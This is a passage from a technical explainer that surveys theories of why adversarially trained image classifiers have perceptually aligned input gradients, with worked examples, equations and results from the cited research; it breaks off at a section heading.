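Those experiments measured accuracy. To study the gradient, Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier is linear, and its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. For example, μ could be (1, 0.2), with variances of 1 and 0.01 in the two coordinates. The second coordinate separates the classes better, since its means lie two standard deviations from zero rather than one, but an attacker can cancel it by moving it only 0.2. The standard gradient points along (1, 20), almost entirely into this fragile coordinate and 76 degrees away from the line that joins the class means.

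Adversarial training finds the same means but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 1, the gradient points along (0.38, 0.18), only 14 degrees from the line between the means. A step along it now takes a point towards the other class. This is as close as the account based on features comes to predicting that gradients can edit images, and it is still some way off. The theorem compares the worst cases over all possible means, and the mean of a class of photographs is a blur rather than a picture of anything.

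### Attacks as a penalty on gradient size

Another explanation uses a short calculation and makes no assumptions about features. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about δ · ∇L, the sum of each pixel's change times its derivative. An attacker chooses δ to make this sum as large as possible within the limit on its size.

Suppose that the gradient is (3, 4). With an l2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient, so it is ε(0.6, 0.8), and the loss rises by ε(1.8 + 3.2) = 5ε. With an l-infinity budget, the attacker can move both pixels by the full ε, and the loss rises by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The 5 is the gradient's l2 norm, and the 7 is its l1 norm, the sum of the magnitudes of its entries. In general, the loss rises by ε times what mathematicians call the dual norm:

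$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} \delta\cdot g$$

The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm. Putting this into the adversarial training objective gives

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_*\right]$$

with an error that grows with ε² if the loss is smooth. For small budgets, then, adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient.

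The type of attack determines which gradients training penalises most. A gradient with a single entry of 5 and one with 10,000 entries of 0.05 both have an l2 norm of 5, so training against l2 attacks penalises them equally. Their l1 norms are 5 and 500, so training against l-infinity attacks penalises the spread-out gradient a hundred times more. Training against l-infinity attacks should therefore lead to sparse maps, with a few large entries and many close to zero.

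A classifier's robustness depends on the size of its gradient relative to its score, not on gradient size alone. In the toy problem, both gradients have an l1 norm of 1, so the attack lowers either score by 0.06. That is enough to change the prediction of the average, whose score is typically only 0.03, but not that of the strong feature, whose score is 1.

Large images make the problem worse, at least before training. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, in many common architectures with random initial weights, the l1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values, so going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 would multiply it by seven. The paper also reports that average gradient size closely matched vulnerability in experiments.

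Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, used the duality to design saliency maps. They chose a penalty on the gradient, then trained against the attack that produces that penalty. Besides the l1 penalty, they tried a group penalty, which treats each patch of the image as a unit and so favours connected regions. They also tried an "elastic net", which adds a squared l2 term to the l1 penalty to make the maps more stable. The table shows some of their results on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Gini index is higher when fewer pixels account for most of the map. DiffROAR is higher when the map's top-ranked pixels are more informative about the class than its bottom-ranked ones.

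| Gradient penalty (strength) | Gini index | DiffROAR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| l1 (0.01) | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| l1 (0.05) | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| l1 (0.10) | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Group (0.10) | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |
| Group (1.00) | 52.70% | 0.40% | 83.80% |
| Elastic net (0.01 and 0.05) | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |

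As the duality predicts, the l1 penalty gave the sparsest maps, and they became sparser as the budget grew. But DiffROAR was highest at the smallest budget and then fell, so a sparser map isn't necessarily more informative.

In another experiment, Gong and colleagues penalised the gradient wherever bird experts had not looked when identifying birds in photographs. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the gradient map and in the experts' gaze map rose from 33.42% to 50.62%, while accuracy fell from 67.58% to 64.99%. Shaping a gradient this way is useful, but it means a gradient map may look human because the model was trained to make it look that way.

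The calculation suggests that one could penalise the gradient directly instead of training against attacks. When Gong and colleagues tried this, the gradient maps stayed unstructured, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising such a penalty. Gradient penalties don't always fail this way, since the one used by Ross and Doshi-Velez did make gradients more legible. But the result of Gong and colleagues shows that two objectives can agree mathematically for small ε and still produce different networks.

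Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) went beyond the one-line approximation in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They studied two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, trained on an objective closely related to adversarial training. As the number of examples and units grows and the budget shrinks towards zero, training leads to a classifier that, among those with the lowest achievable loss, minimises the average dual norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. For l-infinity attacks the dual norm is the l1 norm, which is why the saliency maps are sparse.

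So even a tiny budget can have a visible effect, because it determines the choice between classifiers that are equally good on clean data. The result doesn't cover the toy problem's trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It also assumes that data can occur anywhere in the input space, but most possible grids of pixels look nothing like a photograph.

More fundamentally, the penalty on gradient size can explain why a map has fewer or smaller entries, but not why the remaining ones form a dog. Randomly shuffling a gradient's entries would destroy any outline of a dog without changing the gradient's l1 or l2 norm. Sparsity also does not seem to be what makes editing work, since Engstrom and colleagues got their recognisable features mainly from l2-trained networks, for which the penalty does not favour sparse gradients.

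### Distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a link between robustness and the gradient's direction. Take a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of a linear score, *S(x)* = *z* · *x*. Its gradient is *z* everywhere. The distance from an image *x* to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is

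$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x\cdot z|}{\|z\|_2} = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is also their measure of alignment, which is how far the image extends in the direction of the gradient. For *x* = (2, 1) and *z* = (3, 4), the score is 10 and the norm of *z* is 5, so both the distance and the alignment are 2. For an image of fixed length, the distance is greatest when the gradient is parallel to the image. So in a linear model, a more robust classifier necessarily has a gradient that looks more like its input.

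A constant is enough to break the equality. If the score is *z* · *x* − 5, the same image has a score of 5 and lies only 1 away from the boundary, but its alignment is still 2. Deep networks contain many such constants, called biases. Etmann and colleagues showed that any class score of a ReLU network splits exactly into two parts:

$$S(x) = x\cdot\nabla_x S(x) + b\cdot\nabla_b S(x)$$

where *b* lists the biases. The first part behaves like the linear score, and the second weakens the link. Having many classes weakens it further, because the distance to the nearest boundary depends on the difference between two class scores, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of one. And if the network bends between the image and the boundary, the gradient at the image gives the wrong distance.

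Experiments tested how much of the link between robustness and alignment remains in 16 networks trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet, using penalties of different strengths on the squared gradient norm. The penalty makes networks more robust without adversarial training. On ImageNet, median alignment increased with median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, alignment rose at first and then levelled off.

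Within a single ImageNet network, however, an image's distance from the boundary had no visible relation to its alignment. The inner product between the image and the gradient was centred near zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as along it. The rise in the median reflects a wider spread of these products. The relation is much weaker than the linear model suggests, and one clear-looking map does not establish that the network is robust on that image.

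Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty makes ImageNet networks behave more like linear ones, and that this strengthens the link as robustness grows. In one of their bounds on the distance, the share due to alignment rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 across the ImageNet networks. Alignment could explain why outlines of the input appear in robust gradients, but not why edits add features of another class, since adding or subtracting a copy of the input would only make the existing picture stronger or fainter. The measure also depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether a black pixel is stored as 0, which adds nothing to the inner product, or as −1, which does contribute.

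### Small impurities in every neuron

Tsipras and colleagues' toy classifiers use different features before and after adversarial training. Allen-Zhu and Li argue in *Feature Purification* (2020) that a neural network largely keeps its features and that adversarial training cleans them.

They model an image as *x* = *Mz* + noise. The columns of *M* are *d* elementary patterns, and *z* says how much of each pattern the image contains. Only about *k* entries of *z* are non-zero, so an image combines a few patterns out of many. The label depends on a weighted sum of the entries of *z*, with weights *w\** of similar magnitude. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training of a two-layer ReLU network on such images gives many neurons weights of roughly this form, up to constants:

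$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} w^*_i M_i$$

Each of these neurons has learned one pattern, *M_j*, plus a trace of every other pattern. This trace, called a dense mixture, builds up because each training step adds whatever correlates with the label on average, including the weighted sum of all the patterns.

Suppose there are 10,000 patterns and each image contains 28. Leaving out constants, each unwanted pattern then has a weight of 0.0028. A natural image barely excites the mixture, because only 28 patterns are present and their effects mostly cancel. A perturbation that contains a little of all 10,000 patterns, each with the right sign, excites it about 100 times more than a natural image of the same length. Standard training does not push the model to remove the mixture because its effect on clean images is so small, but the effect becomes visible when training includes adversarial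 examples.

With the same numbers, a small change in the weights could transform the gradient. In a two-layer network of this kind, the input gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weights. Suppose one neuron is active for each of the 28 patterns present. The pure patterns add up to a vector of length √28, or about 5.3. The mixtures all point the same way, so they add up to a length of about 28 × 0.28 = 7.8. Although the mixture is about a quarter as long as the pattern in a single neuron, in the gradient it is longer than all the patterns together. Removing the mixture leaves a sum of patterns that are in the image.

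Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training in this setting gives almost perfect clean accuracy but almost no robustness, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training makes the network almost perfectly robust while changing only a vanishing fraction of the weights. In AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, most neurons kept nearly the same direction during adversarial training. Visualisations of single neurons changed from a car mixed with other patterns to a cleaner car, and the attacks changed from dense noise to patterns that resembled parts of images.

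This explains how noise can hide a good feature, and why a modest amount of retraining can uncover it. But in this model a network can be both accurate and robust, so purification should not reduce accuracy, whereas real robust networks are less accurate on clean images. That loss fits better with the idea that networks give up useful features. Networks could both purify some features and give up others. The dense mixture also correlates with the label, so it might account for some of what networks learn from wrongly labelled images.

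The theory also doesn't easily explain image editing. In the ideal robust network, a neuron stays inactive until its pattern is strong enough to pass a threshold, so small perturbations have little effect. A pattern that is absent from the image therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient. For a photo of a horse, the gradient should highlight the horse but not show how to add stripes to it.

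### Features that share units

Dense mixtures arise in Allen-Zhu and Li's model even though the patterns are at right angles and the network has room for all of them. Another account is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so several features share units and their directions overlap. The overlaps usually do little harm because most features are absent from any one image.

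An attacker can make small overlaps between features add up. Suppose a "fur" feature has an inner product of 0.05 with each of 100 other features. Activating each of the others by 0.1 raises the reading for fur by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, though the image has gained no fur. The perturbation looks like noise because it combines many features that have nothing in common except that they share units with fur.

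Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurs. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one pair of networks they compared closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the non-robust network. However, vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs, and robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters too.

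Nobody can measure superposition directly in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. They tested ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the autoencoders rebuilt activations better the more robust the network was. After the third block of layers, adversarial examples also activated two to four times as many features as clean images. Gorton and Lewis take the better rebuilding as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But a network that had simply discarded its non-robust features would also have fewer features to rebuild, so the result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

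Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. In small linear networks, they predicted the best attack from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This close match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the predicted attack is just the input gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD more or less follows. Their results on transfer are more informative. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

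If the superposition account is right, a class score in a robust network should draw on fewer unrelated features, which would remove speckle from the gradient. Gorton and Lewis mention that superposition could explain the clearer features of robust networks, but they measured overlaps and reconstruction errors, not input gradients. Less overlap also does not guarantee that people will recognize each separate feature. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares 18 networks of varying robustness and finds that even the highly robust ones remain very far from human perception.

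All of these accounts explain why noise disappears better than they explain why following the gradient for many steps produces a believable animal. To explain the latter, researchers have turned to the distribution of natural images. Some theories are based on robustness to changes that leave the data manifold, the thin surface in pixel space near which natural images are assumed to lie. Others treat the classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to probable images.

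## Do these gradients follow the shape of the image data?

Photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and most small changes to a photograph lead out of that part. A gradient that adds fur to an animal must therefore point in one of the few directions that lead from one plausible photograph to another. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue that robust models have such gradients because they are much less sensitive to changes in the other directions.

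### Directions along and away from the data

Srinivas and colleagues assume that images lie on the data manifold itself, a surface along which moving might turn a dog's head or dim the light. The tangent space at an image *x* is the flat space that touches this surface at *x*. It contains the directions in which one can move a very short way without leaving the surface. The matrix *P_x* projects a vector onto the tangent space, keeping the part that lies within it and discarding the rest.

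Any noise vector *u* then splits into two parts at right angles. On-manifold noise, *P_x u*, changes the image into a slightly different plausible image. Off-manifold noise, *u* − *P_x u*, adds something that natural images don't contain. A model output *f*, such as the score for one class, has relative off-manifold robustness if the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the total change:

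$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \le \rho_1$$

On-manifold gradient alignment concerns the gradient itself, and measures the share of its squared length that lies outside the tangent space:

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x f - P_x\nabla_x f\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f\|^2} \le \rho_2$$

A value of 0 means the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space, and 1 means it is at right angles to that space.

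Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two ratios are equal for normally distributed noise as its size shrinks to zero. For example, an image with two pixels might have a horizontal tangent space and a gradient of (3, 1). The off-manifold part of the gradient, (0, 1), has a squared length of 1, and the whole gradient has a squared length of 10, so the second ratio is 1/10. Adding noise (*u*₁, *u*₂), in which each entry has variance σ², changes the output by 3*u*₁ + *u*₂, whose mean square is 9σ² + σ² = 10σ². Off-manifold noise alone changes the output by *u*₂, whose mean square is σ², so the first ratio is also 1/10.

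The theorem is nearly a restatement, because the gradient determines the effect of every tiny change. It does not show that any particular model has a low ratio, and a low ratio is far from automatic in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and Srinivas and colleagues later estimate that its tangent space has 128 dimensions. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length outside that space.

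### What an ideal classifier would ignore

Lying in the tangent space cannot be enough to make a gradient legible, since natural changes to an image include changes to the sky behind a bird. To narrow things down, Srinivas and colleagues consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows the exact distribution of images in each class and gives every class its correct probability. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class *i* is

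$$\nabla_x \log p(i\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid j)$$

Each gradient on the right is the score of a distribution and points towards more probable images of one class. From here on, class scores are called logits to avoid confusion. Strictly, these probabilities are defined only on the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues add slight noise to the data to define them everywhere.

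They then divide each image into signal and distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves only content that is statistically independent of the label, and the remaining pixels are the distractor. If people photographed cats and dogs against the same range of backgrounds, the animal would be the signal and the background the distractor.

Suppose the ideal classifier gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%. At a background pixel, the score is the same for both classes, say 0.4, so the gradient is 0.4 − (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0. At a pixel on the ear, the score might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so the gradient is 1 − (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.6. This difference is the core of their second theorem, that the gradients of Bayes optimal classifiers lie on the signal manifold. The cancellation in the background also requires that the background reveal nothing about the label to someone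 who has already seen the animal, which is slightly more than their definition guarantees.

Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies on the signal manifold. This is a claim about human perception, so no theorem could prove it.

Anything that predicts the label in the data counts as signal, so if most cows in the photographs stand on grass, the grass is signal too, and the ideal classifier's gradient would highlight it. That could help someone debugging a model find a spurious feature, but it also means that a gradient on the signal manifold is not evidence that the model relies on the right features.

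Some datasets may have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of a dataset that mixes natural scenes with pictures of deep space, where even the background carries information about the class. They write that one cannot expect even the ideal classifier's gradient to pick out the important features in such a case.

### Why a uniform penalty has an uneven effect

Adversarial training treats all directions in pixel space alike, and so do training with random noise and penalties on gradient size. It is therefore surprising that these methods should reduce sensitivity mainly off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with the squared gradient penalty, which splits into two parts because the parts of the gradient are at right angles:

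$$L + \lambda\|\nabla_x f\|^2 = L + \lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

For the gradient (3, 1), the penalty is 9λ from the on-manifold component plus λ from the off-manifold component. Training images differ only along the manifold, so a model needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell them apart. Shrinking the on-manifold component therefore eventually raises the loss *L*, whereas the off-manifold component can shrink to zero without raising the loss on the training images. A uniform penalty should thus remove off-manifold sensitivity first and harm accuracy only once it starts to reduce on-manifold sensitivity.

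This adds a detail missing from the account of adversarial training as a penalty on gradient size. The model must still classify real images, and that requirement determines which part of the gradient remains.

The argument is exact for a linear model. Suppose *f(x)* = *w* · *x* is trained with squared error and a penalty on the size of *w*. The best *w* is a weighted sum of the training images, because any component at right angles to all of them would add to the penalty without changing any prediction on them. A perturbation at right angles to all the training images therefore does not change the output. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

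The argument is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned to classify real photographs from patterns that people cannot see. If those patterns help classify real photographs, the photographs must vary in them, so the patterns belong to the true data manifold and removing them discards information useful for classification. Perhaps some of the noise in a standard gradient is useful and some remains only because nothing in training removed it.

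### Measuring sensitivity on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues tested their account on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used three kinds of robust training: a penalty on the squared gradient norm, randomized smoothing, and adversarial training with l2-bounded PGD attacks. They varied the strength of each from almost nothing to far too much.

To estimate the tangent space, Srinivas and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. Changing one of these numbers slightly moves the rebuilt image in one direction, and the 128 directions together span the tangent space. They projected random noise onto this space for the on-manifold test and onto the directions at right angles to it for the off-manifold test. They then compared how much the two kinds of noise, scaled to the same size, changed the class probabilities.

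With little or no robust training, off-manifold noise changed the output more than on-manifold noise did. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same, until on-manifold noise had the larger effect. Training that was stronger still also reduced on-manifold sensitivity, and accuracy dropped steeply. All three methods showed this pattern, as the argument about trade-offs predicts.

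The autoencoder is the weak point of this test. It represents each image with only 128 numbers, so it probably discards fine texture. The test would then count that texture as off-manifold even if real photographs contain it. The result shows that robust networks become less sensitive to whatever the autoencoder leaves out, which might include useful detail.

### Comparing gradients with diffusion scores

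To find out whether these networks also had legible gradients, Srinivas and colleagues needed something to compare the gradients with. Nobody has the Bayes optimal classifier for photographs, so they used the score of the image distribution, estimated with a diffusion model. Such a model contains a denoiser *D*, which takes a noisy image and the noise level σ and returns its best guess at the clean image. The estimated score is

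$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

If a pixel is 0.9, the denoiser's estimate is 0.65 and σ is 0.5, the score at that pixel is (0.65 − 0.9)/0.5² = −1, so darkening the pixel would make the image more probable.

They compared this score with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, or Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. LPIPS passes two images through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and measures how far apart the resulting activations are. Earlier research found that LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well.

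On CIFAR-10, the gradients grew more similar to the score as robust training became stronger, peaked at an intermediate strength, and then grew less similar. On full-size ImageNet, where Srinivas and colleagues used existing robust networks, similarity rose with robustness. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they also trained networks with excessive budgets, and both similarity and accuracy declined. They distinguish three regimes:

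| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on the manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops sharply | Falling |

The most robust network is therefore not necessarily the best choice for debugging. Benchmarks reward insensitivity to attacks whether or not the attacks stay on the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a model should be no more robust than the Bayes optimal classifier, since even an ideal classifier must change its prediction when an image of a cat is changed into an image of a dog.

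Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion score is only a proxy for the ideal gradient. It includes the background, which should cancel in the ideal gradient, so the comparison doesn't test the distinction between signal and distractor. LPIPS is also a measure for comparing images, and a gradient drawn as a picture is an unusual image. No people rated the gradients in this study. Still, the measure peaked in the middle of the range, and the gradients shown from both ends look worse than those near the peak.

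In a separate experiment, Srinivas and colleagues adapted a design by Shah and colleagues, placing each MNIST digit above or below a letter "A". The letter is a distractor: it is always the same, so it carries no information about the digit. They added noise to the digit or to the letter and compared the effects. A standard ResNet-18 was more robust to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much more so. This supports the idea that robust networks ignore distractors, though a fixed letter in its own half of the image is easier to ignore than the background of a photograph.

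### A density hidden in the logits

The comparison with diffusion scores also has a justification that does not depend on manifolds. In an energy-based model, the energy *E(x)* of an image determines its probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for images, because it sums over every possible grid of pixels. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the logits of any classifier define such a model. They treat the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised density for an image *x* together with a label *y*:

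$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{S_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Dividing this by its sum over all classes gives back the usual softmax probabilities, so the classifier works exactly as before. But the density also gives the input gradient a new meaning. *Z* does not depend on the image, so

$$\nabla_x \log p(x,y) = \nabla_x S_y(x)$$

The gradient of a logit is then a score: it points towards images to which the model assigns a higher density for that class. If the model's density were close to the true one, following the gradient would lead to realistic images of the class. Adding suitable noise at each step would give Langevin dynamics, a standard way to draw varied samples from a density. This would explain editing and generation more directly than the other accounts.

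However, ordinary training gives no reason to expect the density to be right. Logits of 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0 (88% and 12%), but they make the density at that image *e*¹⁰⁰ times larger. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits doesn't change the loss, and that number can vary from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret later used this to question gradient explanations.

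Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained the density as well. In addition to using the usual cross-entropy loss, they trained their joint energy-based model (JEM) to assign lower energy to real images and higher energy to images it generates by Langevin dynamics. The generated images replace the sum over all possible images, so *Z* never has to be computed. On CIFAR-10, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy and an FID of 38.4, while a standard classifier reached 95.8%&nbsp;accuracy.

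### How adversarial training resembles fitting a density

Adversarial training includes no term for the density of images. But Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that it has a similar structure, because both methods use gradient steps to make an image that strongly affects the network's output, then adjust the weights to reduce that effect. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, worked out the resemblance by writing the cross-entropy loss as a difference between two energies:

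$$L(x,y) = E(x,y) - E(x), \qquad E(x,y) = -S_y(x), \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}$$

The joint energy *E(x, y)* is low when the image fits the label, and the marginal energy *E(x)* is low when the image is probable whatever its label. An attack increases the loss, partly by finding a nearby image with higher joint energy. The weight update then lowers that image's joint energy. Over many images, these updates make the energy low and flat around real photographs. Energy-based training reaches a similar result by the opposite method, finding images with low energy and raising their energy.

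Zhu and colleagues observed these changes in the joint energy throughout 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The updates had no consistent effect on the marginal energy. They reasoned that the marginal energy might add noise to generated images, and generating images with the gradient of the joint energy alone did improve them.

They also expected random noise to have a weaker version of the same effect, since it sometimes produces high-energy neighbours by chance. Classifiers trained with noise of 24/255 produced recognisable cars, birds and ships, while at 8/255 the objects were hard to make out. This result fits their account and the one based on off-manifold robustness equally well.

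Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), which adds an explicit density term to adversarial training, improved the images further, lowering the FID from 60.90 to 38.24. Ordinary adversarial training had therefore learned the density only partially.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure directly how well each model's score matched the score of the data, using

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x E(x,y)\|^2 - \mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2 E(x,y)\right]$$

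where the last term adds up the energy's second derivatives. Lower is better, and the values were 6.97 for a standard classifier, 2.83 after adversarial training, 0.33 for JEM and 0.023 for JEAT. This looks like strong support but is not. A model with a completely flat energy, whose gradient is zero everywhere, would get exactly 0, and a perfect match would give a negative value. By this measure, all four models did worse than no gradient at all. In a network of ReLU units, moreover, the second derivatives of a logit are zero almost everywhere, which leaves only half the mean squared gradient norm. The ranking may show merely that the gradients became smaller.

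*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacking a standard CIFAR-10 network with PGD produced images with much lower marginal energy than real photographs. The network's implied density was therefore higher for the adversarial images than for the real ones. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class raised the marginal energy instead, so the direction of the change depends on the attack. This complicates the description in *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) of adversarial examples as high-energy points that training pulls back towards the data, though that description does fit the joint energy with the correct label.

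Mirza and colleagues found that the difference in energy between a photograph and its attacked version is small in robust networks and tends to shrink towards zero as robustness increases. They compared published CIFAR-10 models with between 49.25% and 70.69% accuracy under attack. The density around real images is therefore smoother in more robust models, but a smooth density can still be wrong. The newer models in fact needed more steps to generate meaningful images than an older, less robust one.

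In a follow-up paper, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) found that robust classifiers used as generators have limits in balancing image quality against variety. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies joint energy-based models (JEMs), which learn both to classify images and to model their distribution. Its subtitle places a "human alignment sweet spot" between these two aims, an intermediate optimum like the Bayes-aligned regime.

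### Near the photographs and far from them

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, from March 2026, provides evidence that most images a robust model classifies confidently do not resemble photographs, though one might expect them to if the model's gradient follows the data. The paper defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample from this set, the researchers started from uniform random noise and followed the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passed 90%.

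They measured the number of dimensions in which the samples vary with the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_*j* is the variance along the *j*-th principal direction, the directions being ordered from the most variance to the least. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. Photographs of a CIFAR-10 class have a ratio of about 10. For a standard network's perceptual manifold the ratio was about 3,060, almost the full 3,072, and even for the most robust networks it was about 250.

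The researchers then compared the principal directions of photographs with those of the network's samples. They took the smallest set of directions that accounts for 90% of the variance in the photographs, took the same number from the samples, and averaged the cosines of the angles between the two sets. Standard networks scored no better than chance, and the most robust ones scored only slightly better. Most samples looked like noise, but the researchers recognised a horse, a dog and a deer among those from a network with 71% accuracy under attack. All three came from classes with participation ratios of 140 or less.

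These numbers depend partly on the sampling method. A tiny change to random noise is enough to make a standard network confident, so its samples remain mostly noise, which varies in every direction. The 90% threshold is also strict for robust networks, which typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%. Many real photographs therefore fall outside the perceptual manifold of their own class.

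More importantly, the 2026 experiment measures something different from the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues. They compared the gradient at real images with a tangent space that differs from image to image. The 2026 experiment compares the overall spread of a whole region of pixel space, most of it far from any photograph, with the overall spread of photographs.

A model can do perfectly on one measure and fail on the other. Suppose images have two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and photographs vary only in the first. If the logit for "cat" is 10*x*₁ and the logit for "not cat" is 0, the gradient is (10, 0) everywhere, so it lies entirely in the tangent space. But the model is more than 90% confident of "cat" whenever *x*₁ is above 0.22, whatever the value of *x*₂. Samples that start from random noise would vary most in *x*₂, the direction in which photographs do not vary. Ignoring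 off-manifold changes can make a perceptual manifold large, because the model stays confident however much off-manifold noise one adds.

The 2026 result is thus compatible with off-manifold robustness near photographs, but harder to reconcile with the stronger form of the energy-based account, in which a robust classifier's logits approximate the density of images everywhere. If they did, an image with a very high logit should usually look like a member of the class.

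An experiment by Mirza and colleagues supports this distinction between near and far. They used a single robust classifier to generate CIFAR-10 images from different starting points. Random noise gave an FID of 357, noise with the average and covariance of a class's images gave 65, and a random mix of the class's main directions of variation gave 97. The classifier's gradient was therefore far more useful when the path began in a region resembling the data. Training a version of the classifier under an l2 budget lowered the FIDs from the two class-based starting points to 28 and 31.

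Adversarial training gives little reason to expect good gradients far from the training images. Under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 training image can move an l2 distance of at most 1.7, whereas uniform noise typically lies at least 16 from any given photograph. Even models trained specifically to estimate scores have this difficulty. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that learned scores are inaccurate where data are scarce, and that adding noise during training helps to fill those gaps. Edits to a real photograph start where the gradient is most trustworthy, but a large edit can move the image well outside the region that adversarial training covered.

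## Can a model have such gradients without adversarial training, and do they make it robust?

If robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients because they are insensitive to changes that lead away from the data, other ways of making a network insensitive to such changes should also produce these gradients. In 2019, Kaur and colleagues had already looked for them in classifiers trained without adversarial examples. They used randomized smoothing, which makes classifiers robust by adding random noise.

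### Averaging over noise

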